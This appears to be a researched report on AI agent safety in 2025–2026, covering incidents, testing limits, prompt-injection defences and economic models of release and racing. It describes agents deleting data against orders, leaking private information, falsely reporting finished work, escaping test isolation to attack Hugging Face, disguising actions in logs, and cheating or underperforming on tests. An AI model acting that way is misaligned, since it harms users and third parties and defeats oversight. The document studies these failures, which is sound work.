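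In one case, a researcher who was not the owner of an agent called Ash asked it to keep a password secret, then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually proposed resetting its whole email account and asked her to confirm, which she did. Ash then wiped its email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash's owner had to reinstall the program. Ash had followed safety advice by asking for approval before a drastic step, but it had asked the wrong person.

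Agents also carried out most requests from strangers unless they looked obviously harmful. One gave a researcher a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another refused to provide a Social Security number that appeared in its owner's email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it, including the number and the owner's bank and medical details.

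The study describes eleven such cases. In others, agents wasted computing power in endless loops, obeyed someone who pretended to be their owner, or passed unsafe practices on to one another. Several agents reported finishing work they had not finished. In five further cases, the attempts failed. For example, agents refused to help forge an email and resisted some attempts at manipulation.

Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate failure rates. They correctly argue that one example can prove that a weakness exists, while proving that a system is robust takes far more evidence. But this approach limits what the study can establish about products on sale. The participants were experts looking for weaknesses, and the agents had unusually broad permissions. The software was also immature. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and people had to help with much of the setup. A commercial agent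 with tighter permissions might have avoided some of the damage, though better permissions alone would not ensure that an agent followed the right people's instructions.

More polished agents have misbehaved in open settings too. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that agents using OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions online during its tests (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). In one case, an agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*).

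Realistic tests can put outsiders at risk. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 during another organisation's safety evaluation. Agents looked for weaknesses in Epoch's live website and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data. Researchers can avoid such accidents by isolating the test environment from the internet, but they learn less about how agents treat real websites and people.

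### Whether tests can reveal hidden aims

Some laws and safety policies now call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests cannot provide it. These tests record what a model does, so a model that conceals an aim throughout a test leaves the same record as one that never had it.

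Clean safety tests are evidence that a model has no dangerous aim, unless the model could conceal such an aim perfectly. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has one. If the model would pass every test either way, the chance is still 10% after a million tests. But if a model with that aim would reveal it in 1 test in 1,000, then 3,000 clean tests reduce the chance to about 0.5%.

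Some evidence suggests that current models are far from perfect at concealment. They sometimes mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test, and the agents in the 2026 incidents did little to hide what they had done. But researchers can only count the models they catch, so they can learn little from this evidence about any model that conceals its aims well.

Seth and Sankarapu limit their claim to the gravest risks. They accept that behavioural tests are often enough to measure bias or show that a model has a particular ability. They examined 21 laws, policies and recommendations, including the EU's AI Act and a California law on frontier AI. In the seven they studied most closely, the evidence required did not match what independent evaluators could obtain. Deciding what a law implicitly requires takes judgement, so other researchers might classify some of these rules differently.

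Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use and more often exploited loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute found models can sometimes underperform on purpose when told to. This shows that models can deceive evaluators, but not that they tend to do so unprompted. Anthropic reported no sign of deliberate underperformance in its monitoring of Claude Opus 5, and concluded that the model's attempts to get around restrictions were aimed at finishing the user's task.

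Researchers can also examine what happens inside the model. A linear probe is a simple statistical test that detects a pattern, such as one associated with lying, in the numbers a model computes. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes detected 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. In another, teams with tools for studying a model's internal workings were much better at uncovering hidden objectives than a team without access to the necessary data.

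These results are promising, but even a 1% error rate would produce mostly false alarms when deception is rare. If 100 responses in a million were deceptive, the probe would catch nearly all of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so people would have to investigate roughly 100 alarms for each real case. Researchers also need examples of deception to develop a probe, and it may miss kinds of deception unlike those examples.

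Few outsiders can use these methods, because laboratories seldom let them examine a model's internal workings. Seth and Sankarapu want companies that already give evaluators early access to give them this kind of evidence too. They don't claim it could rule out a hidden aim, since the science of models' internal workings is still too immature.

### Where safety methods have improved

Progress is clearest in defending against prompt injection. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, improved more here than in any other part of its agent safety tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, the share of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

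A model that failed in none of 129 scenarios could still have a failure rate of up to about 2.3%, and that bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. The comparison between the two models is stronger evidence because both faced the same broader test. According to TechFeed, Claude models had also come close to perfect scores on the benchmark built from the 2025 competition, so its makers replaced it. In 2025, the attacks in that benchmark had made most models break nearly every kind of rule within 100 attempts.

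Other developers besides Anthropic also made progress. In late 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests that covers 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best against prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. An earlier Gemini model had done worst in the second competition.

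Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and use to build an agent, had the worst result, at 94.3%. By late 2026, some laboratories could make prompt injection fairly difficult, but a vendor could still choose a model with almost no resistance to it. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls what it publishes, though it also develops safety tests with Nvidia.

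Safeguards outside the model have also helped. In one set of coding tests, they reduced the success rate of single attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%, according to VentureBeat. The AI Security Institute has measured how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safety rules. UKTN (2025) reports that this time rose from minutes to several hours, about a 40-fold increase.

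A safeguard that takes several hours to bypass is a serious obstacle for a casual user but a small one for a determined criminal, and the AI Security Institute found a way past every system it tested. The abilities these safeguards are meant to restrict have also grown. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models completed half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2025, compared with just over a tenth in early 2024.

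Better training explains part of the improvement. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a prompt injection test in which some open models without safety training failed more than 80% of the time. Safety-trained versions failed much less often. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that deliberate training also explains why agents now follow rules better in ordinary work.

Recent results for reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task, also suggest that developers' choices matter. In Gray Swan's tests of three models released within a few months of one another, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The models differ in many ways, so training may not explain the whole gap, but the two low rates show that capable agents need not cheat often.

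Progress on one problem does not always carry over to another. Claude Opus 5 had Anthropic's best results yet in an automated test of its behaviour, but it made slightly more false factual claims than Opus 4.8. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. If so, companies will need to limit the damage from successful attacks even as those attacks become rarer.

### The gaps that remained in 2026

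The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments that act too early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Bengio and colleagues identify gaps in the data as well as in the tests. Criminals already use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, but researchers have little systematic information about how often this happens or how much harm it causes. In a foreword to the report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that methods for managing the risks are still immature, with few quantitative benchmarks.

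Companies already have to make decisions without the missing evidence. In 2025, several could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. This was more cautious than treating an inconclusive test as a pass, but it meant that safety depended less on what the models could do and more on how well the safeguards worked, which was also uncertain.

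ShellBench and Gray Swan's tracker have since filled part of the gap in benchmarks by letting outsiders compare many models on the same tasks. But both still measure agents in tests rather than in real use. To calculate the rate of serious failures per million real tasks, researchers would need to know how many tasks customers give agents and how many go badly wrong. Developers have records of the tasks but seldom publish them, and some failures go unnoticed.

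## Does releasing agents teach what needs to be known in time?

The case for iterative deployment assumes that people learn important things about agents only by using them, and that this learning comes before the harm becomes too great. In two economic models, much depends on where the learning comes from. Experience with agents in 2025 and 2026 shows what companies learned from use and how quickly.

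### When slow adoption is best

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast a society should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but may turn out to be very harmful. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may at some point cause a disaster. For AI, this could mean mass unemployment, disinformation that harms democracy, or cyberattacks that disrupt production. If a disaster happens, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. The damage is greater if the technology has become more capable.

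Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. Suppose μ, the probability that a disaster is coming, starts at 20%, and that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, μ has fallen to about 8%.

In the simplest version of the model, a sector should switch when

N − O > μ × λ × η × C

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is the yearly gain from switching. On the right, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if one is coming, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and C is the total future loss from being stuck. C includes the old output that the sector can no longer return to, plus any damage in excess of the new technology's output.

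As μ falls, switching becomes worthwhile in more sectors, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption should therefore begin slowly and speed up later. If the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should usually be adopted more slowly, because faster improvement makes a later disaster worse and makes the loss from a short delay small compared with the gains still to come.

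In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, where the old technology grows by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. These numbers depend heavily on inputs that they admit are very uncertain. The example also assumes that the new technology starts no better than the old one. At 2.6% growth, it is only about 6% better after ten years, so society loses little by waiting. An agent that already saves people hours of work would be worth adopting sooner.

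In this model, companies left to themselves adopt too fast because other people bear part of the damage. One remedy is to let low-risk sectors adopt freely while high-risk ones wait until a disaster looks less likely. For example, a shop could use an agent to track parcels while a power station waited.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their model that society learns about the danger at the same speed however much it uses the technology. They chose this for simplicity, though they think people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They accept that society might learn more from early use, or that early use might add to the risk, and suggest that this could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first.

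### When people learn only from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. His model has two periods, and in each a regulator decides what share of the possible uses of AI to allow. Allowing every use brings a benefit b, but with probability μ, AI is harmful and also does damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals x, the share of uses allowed in that period, so the regulator can learn of the harm then only by allowing some uses.

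If no harm appears, the regulator's estimate of μ falls to

μ(1 − x) / (μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ)

For example, if the initial estimate μ is 35% and the regulator allows half of all uses, a first period without visible harm lowers the estimate to about 21%.

Suppose the regulator can ban AI again if it turns out to be harmful. It should then allow everything at once as long as

b − μd + v(1 − μ)b > 0

where v is the weight it gives to the second period. The first part, b − μd, is the expected result of the first period, and the rest is the benefit of carrying on if AI proves safe. This means the regulator may do best by accepting an expected loss in order to learn. If the damage is three times the benefit, v is 0.9 and μ is 35%, the expected loss in the first period is 5% of b, but the expected gain in the second is about 59% of b.

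The table shows how much the model would allow in the first period with the same numbers, for a slightly optimistic regulator (μ = 30%) and a slightly pessimistic one (μ = 35%). The right-hand column assumes that researchers learn only in the laboratory and have a 50% chance of discovering any harm before the second period. (These figures come from solving Gans's equations directly, because his January 2024 draft misprints one of the formulas.)

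| | Learning only from use | Learning only in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| **Adoption can be reversed** | Everything, for both regulators | Everything if optimistic, nothing if pessimistic |
| **Adoption is permanent** | About 59% if optimistic, 46% if pessimistic | Nothing, for both regulators |

Without any way to learn, the optimist would allow everything and the pessimist nothing. When adoption is permanent, learning from use makes the optimist more careful and the pessimist bolder. Learning in the laboratory gives both a reason to wait, as Acemoglu and Lensman found. The two papers disagree mainly because one assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, and the other assumes that they learn about it through use.

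Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products that behave the same way outside the laboratory, such as many drugs and building materials, but less well when the effects depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change people's behaviour once millions use it. Agents have both kinds of effect. Researchers can test whether an agent obeys instructions in a malicious email, but they can't easily test how much a user will trust the agent after six months.

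Neither model fits agents very well. In Gans's model, using AI everywhere is certain to reveal any harm, and the regulator responds at once. In practice, failures can go unnoticed, and the people who notice them may not have the power to stop the agent. In both models, what people learn about the technology also stays true as they adopt more of it. But companies replace the AI models inside their agents every few months, so some of what people learn may soon be out of date.

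### What Anthropic learned from its users

Some facts about agents can be learned only from their use. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines sessions with Claude Code and 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers built on the company's models.

New users of Claude Code let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. The longest stretches of unsupervised work also grew, with the longest 0.1% of turns going from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. This growth was smooth and did not jump with each new model, so Anthropic thinks users' growing trust and ambition explain part of it. A test before release could not have shown this, because the trust developed over months of use.

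Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users had switched from approving every action to watching for problems. It argues that rules requiring approval for every action would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. But most interruptions had little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to add or correct technical information (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). People who step in to correct an agent's code may still miss a dangerous action that looks routine.

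Of the tool calls made by customers' agents, 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be higher, because a task can take many actions. If every tool call had the same 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that made 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. Most of these actions would presumably do no harm, since sending emails is often the agent's job.

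A developer can have a million records of an agent's actions without knowing what the agent was doing. Anthropic had Claude classify the tool calls and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The company also could not connect its customers' separate requests into whole tasks or reliably tell real work from tests, and several of the riskiest groups of actions looked like security tests.

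Anthropic also published the study fairly late, almost nine months after Claude Code's general release, when the number of users had already doubled since January. By releasing the product, Anthropic learned something useful about how people supervise agents. But the study didn't measure how often agents harm anyone, which a cautious customer would most like to know.

### A weakness in Perplexity's browser

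Outsiders can learn from a release too. Perplexity launched Comet, its browser with a built-in agent, in July 2025. That month, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that hidden instructions on a web page could take control of the agent. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib explained in *Agentic Browser Security* that they were studying such attacks while building a similar agent for Brave. They had a commercial interest in finding a rival's flaws, but they also knew where to look.

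Swipe Insight summarises Brave's record of what happened next:

- **25 July:** Brave reported the weakness to Perplexity.
- **27 July:** Perplexity made a first repair.
- **28 July:** Brave found the repair incomplete and sent more details.
- **13 August:** The weakness appeared to be fixed.
- **20 August:** Brave published its findings. Further tests then showed that the repair was still incomplete, so Brave reported the problem again.

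In October, Brave published another attack on Comet. The attack hid instructions in images, using text too faint for people to see. PPC Land reports that Brave told Perplexity on 2 October that it planned to publish, and published on 21 October. That day, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that Brave's account did not make clear whether the latest vulnerabilities had been fixed. Willison (2025) added that he remained deeply sceptical of browser agents in general because such attacks were so easy to demonstrate.

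Perplexity responded quickly but did not fix the problem for good. Brave could test each repair only because it had access to the product. Millions of customers did not need access too, so a limited release to security researchers might have taught Perplexity the same lesson with less risk. The Gray Swan competition that spring had already shown the general danger, so Perplexity had good reason to expect that Comet would be vulnerable before its release showed exactly how.

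The findings may have helped other companies. Kaul Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in ChatGPT Atlas, which came out that October. This is Brave's own account of its influence, but if it is right, publishing one company's mistake led to improvements in another's product within about two months.

### The deleted database at Replit

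Also in July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted a live database with records of more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent then told him he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back.

Lemkin described this publicly as it happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and within days the company began separating the databases its agent used for development from those that held live data.

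Programmers had kept test data apart from live data for decades, so Replit did not need a customer's accident to learn why. A supporter of early release could still point out that the user noticed the failure, recovered his data and prompted a repair that protected other customers. But the case also shows the danger of relying on an agent's own account of its mistakes, since a less persistent customer might have believed the agent and given up on recoverable data.

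### The Hugging Face attack

The most serious incident of 2026 began before any release. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents that did most of the damage used an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to sell.

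METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test would score them. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had found their answers, so much of the attack could not have improved their scores.

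The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report show that staff had seen warning signs for weeks.

| Date (2026) | Warning | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
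| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | The information did not reach the leaders who handled the July alert in a form that showed them its importance. |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. | Staff traced the activity to a test and decided not to stop it. |
| 5 July | An alert followed the crash of a system the agents had overloaded. | Staff took the system offline and closed the weaknesses they had found. Tests resumed on 7 July. |
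| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity. | Staff investigated, began stopping the tests and connected them to the attack the next day. |

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, after Hugging Face confirmed that both companies were looking at some of the same stolen credentials. This was about eight weeks after the first observation in May.

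OpenAI learned from its investigation that the test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from this group. The company is therefore training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. It also found that its existing monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running them on these tests. Staff who receive the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

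The tests also lacked the protections that customers' agents have. With ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions, models could be more than 100 times less likely to break into the surrounding computer systems during the same kind of test. OpenAI measured this itself after the incident, and the result may not hold for other tasks. But it means a model can be more dangerous during internal testing than when customers use it.

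Slower release would not have prevented the attack unless the company had also tested more slowly or in better isolation. The incident also does not show that laboratories can learn everything they need without release. OpenAI had complete control of these agents and detailed records of their actions, and its staff still failed to see how serious the early signs were. A vendor that runs agents on another company's model would usually see much less.

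A company that learns from logs needs to know that they describe what happened, but even good logs can mislead. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw changed the records that its monitors and scoring programs rely on. Both could be right, since an agent can run a misleading command without altering the log.

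METR and Redwood's account is the main independent check on OpenAI's, but it covers only part of what happened. Three researchers spent six days at the company and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The warnings in May and OpenAI's handling of the incident were outside their remit. The roughly 1,300 transcripts they had were so long that they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, and the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove private information before publication. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its decisions about the report, though it stands by its conclusions.

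### Other incidents and the records of them

Several other cases became public in 2026. The table shows where each one arose and who reported it.

| Incident | Where it arose | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents used login details they had found online to create a page on Hugging Face, about six weeks before the main attack. | Training | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's long-running model published results that it had orders to share only inside the company. | Employees' use | OpenAI |
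| An agent began deleting Summer Yue's inbox and ignored her attempts to stop it. | Personal use | Yue |
| Agents using OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised actions online. | Government tests | The AI Security Institute |
| Agents looked for weaknesses in Epoch AI's live website. | Another organisation's safety tests | Epoch AI |

Only one of these five came from ordinary use, but that does not mean testing is more dangerous. Laboratories and government testers record what agents do and have staff who look for misbehaviour. Customers may not realise that an agent caused a problem, and a business that does realise has good reason to keep quiet.

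Incident databases have the same weakness. The AI Incident Database, which anyone can add to, relies mostly on news reports, and the OECD's incident monitor uses software to find cases in the news. Both are useful for learning what kinds of harm occur. But journalists are more likely to report a dramatic failure at a famous company than a series of small errors at an unknown one, and they can report only what someone reveals. A database of news reports would have contained nothing about the May 2026 events inside OpenAI until the company described them months later.

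These records also omit how many tasks agents carried out, so they cannot give a failure rate. If reported incidents double in a year, agents may have become less safe, people may have used them twice as much, or journalists may have become more interested.

### How well the conditions for learning held

Releasing agents in stages works only if people notice failures, can undo them, pass on the lessons in time, and can apply those lessons to the next system. In these cases, people mostly noticed failures that were easy to see. Lemkin knew his database was gone because he needed it. Brave's researchers found the weakness in Comet because they went looking for it. OpenAI's staff saw parts of what their agents were doing but didn't recognize what it meant. Better monitoring, for which the company already had the tools, could have solved much of that problem. A solution is less obvious for leaks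 and small errors in customers' businesses, where the developer sees only fragments of the work and the customer may see only the result.

Whether people could undo the damage depended more on what the agent could access than on how quickly anyone reacted. Replit's customer got his data back because a copy existed. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but it could not undo the exposure of private code. Gans's model supports early release when damage can be undone and much greater caution when it can't. Customers can also make damage from their own uses easier to undo by keeping backups and delaying payments. Gans points out that when adoption is reversible, such precautions reduce the value of learning through rapid release, because each mistake does less harm.

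Lessons sometimes spread faster between companies than within one. If Kaul Sahib is right, OpenAI applied Brave's findings about a competitor's product within about two months of reading them. Yet around six weeks after an OpenAI team first saw agents using a message board, the leaders responding to the July alert did not know that the board existed. Publication helps companies learn from each other, but learning within a company depends on who must report a warning and who has the authority to stop a test. Releasing more products would not settle either question.

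Some lessons from these cases concern people and the systems around the model, and are likely to hold for the next model too: users approve more as they gain experience, live data should be kept apart from test data, and monitors should cover tests as well as products. Findings about how a particular model behaves go out of date sooner. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents increased over a single training run, so even a careful study at the start of that run would have underestimated the problem by the end. The company also warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

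## Does competition force companies to release early?

A company that tests an agent for an extra month gives its rivals a month to release theirs. If being first matters enough, each company may cut its testing because it expects the others to do the same, even though all of them would rather test for longer. This is called a race dynamic. AI companies feel this pressure, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both allowed for it in their safety policies. But companies have held products back without losing their place in the industry, so they still have a choice.

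### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The model uses five quantities:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and µ.
- **µ** is the importance of capability. When it is high, a team gains little speed by taking risks.
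- **s** is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **e** is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

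Suppose two teams are competing, e and µ are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team cuts its safety to 0.8, it wins 68% of the time, and its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. The other team then has a reason to cut its own safety.

Once both teams reach a safety level of 0.5, neither gains by cutting further. A team that went down to 0.4 would win more often, but it would cause so many more disasters that its payoff would fall from 0.25 to about 0.24. Going up to 0.6 would also lower its payoff slightly. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, because neither team can gain by changing its choice alone. Each team's payoff is now half what it was with complete safety, and half of all races end in disaster.

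The general formula comes from comparing the gain and the cost of a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

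| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. They can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner of a large race is then likely to be a very capable team that had no need to cut corners on safety. For example, with µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

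In Armstrong and colleagues' model, less enmity always reduces the risk, so they recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study another remedy, a promise by companies to share very large profits.

The most surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leading team takes more risks if it knows a rival is close. However, secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach an agreement.

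### When racing stops being the best choice

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), however, looks at rivalry between countries and argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest, because it increases several kinds of risk, may bring smaller benefits than its supporters expect, and makes opponents more likely to race. People who favour racing often disagree because they treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

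The danger of racing can change a country's best choice. Suppose a country values winning at 10, a slow and safe outcome for both sides at 6, and a disaster at 0. If its rival goes slowly, the country can expect 10 × (1 − d) from racing, where d is the chance that racing ends in disaster. It therefore does better by racing if d is below 40% and by going slowly if d is above 40%.

Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* includes comments from two researchers who disagree over whether AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, writes that the leading American companies feel locked in one. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, denies that they are in one, because he thinks the danger was so great by the summer of 2026 that a company should stop even if no others do. He thinks this would also make it easier for others to stop, and adds that his argument depends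 on how great the danger is. Hammond could be right about how executives see their position even if Irving is right about what they should do.

The pressure to release early also depends heavily on how bad it is to lose. In Armstrong and colleagues' worst case, a rival's victory is as bad for a team as a disaster, so the team has nothing to lose by taking risks. Coming second in the market for agents is much less serious, because several companies can sell agents at once and each can release a better one a few months later.

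Companies also compete with the same rivals repeatedly. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game by Domingos and Han that models this. Two companies choose "Safe" or "Unsafe" in each round of a race that lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. Unsafe always earns more in that round, but unsafe choices raise the chance that the company will lose all its earnings when the race ends. The careless company therefore bears the risk itself, as it does in an earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019).

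*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people in a race of this kind responded to their opponent's previous choice and were more likely to choose Unsafe when they were behind. If people respond to a rival's carelessness, they may also respond to its caution. The experiment suggests that companies trying to catch up are the most likely to cut corners on safety, but it cannot show how a company's board would behave with billions of dollars at stake.

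Armstrong and colleagues' model also has no customers, courts or regulators. In *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of their work, one reader suggested adding a government regulator and argued that AI might have to be safe in some respects to work at all. Customers who can switch suppliers or sue also give companies a reason to be careful, at least about failures that are easy to trace to the agent.

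### Shorter testing periods

The best-known sign of a race is a Financial Times report from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time allowed for safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for newer models. One tester called this "reckless" and thought the company should be getting more cautious.

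When Obsolete, a publication about AI, asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's new safety framework, which came out four days after the Semafor article. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it has built automated tests that can keep up. It says experts will still carry out slower studies.

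This is a reasonable answer for a small update to a model that OpenAI already knows well. It is less convincing for a new model with new abilities, because people need time to look for failures that nobody has written a test for. A few days of automated tests also cannot rule out rare disasters.

The report is good evidence that some testers had much less time, but weaker evidence that competition was the cause. A company that improves its models every few weeks would have less time to test each one even if it had no rivals. But it could skip some versions and test the others for longer, and fear of falling behind is an obvious reason not to. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each cause mattered. Even a former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that they could never really tell what the company had promised on safety or whether it had kept those promises.

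In an opinion column in The New Indian Express, B Ravindran of IIT Madras and Jayat Joshi of the Secure AI Futures Lab write that the time the UK AI Security Institute gets to test models before release has "reportedly" fallen from five weeks to five days. They do not give a source or say which models they mean. The claim needs confirmation from the Institute or an AI lab before anyone relies on it.

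Ravindran and Joshi also suggest that the pressure comes partly from investors. Laboratories raised enormous sums by promising artificial general intelligence, so one that stops advancing can look imprudent. A company with no close rival could feel this pressure too.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's safety framework allows for the possibility that a rival will be careless. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI promises strong safeguards before it releases a model that could significantly increase the risk of such harm. If another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it:

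- rigorously confirms what the other developer has done
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk
- announces the change publicly
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to show this.

The reasoning is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm. But several companies could apply the same reasoning one after another. Each could stay slightly safer than the most careless company while all of them moved towards that company's level of safety.

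Rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't invoke this exception. OpenAI's safety advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. These provisions show that OpenAI expected competitive pressure, but not that it had lowered a safeguard because of it. The framework also has little bearing on ordinary agent failures, such as a deleted database, because they fall far below its definition of severe harm.

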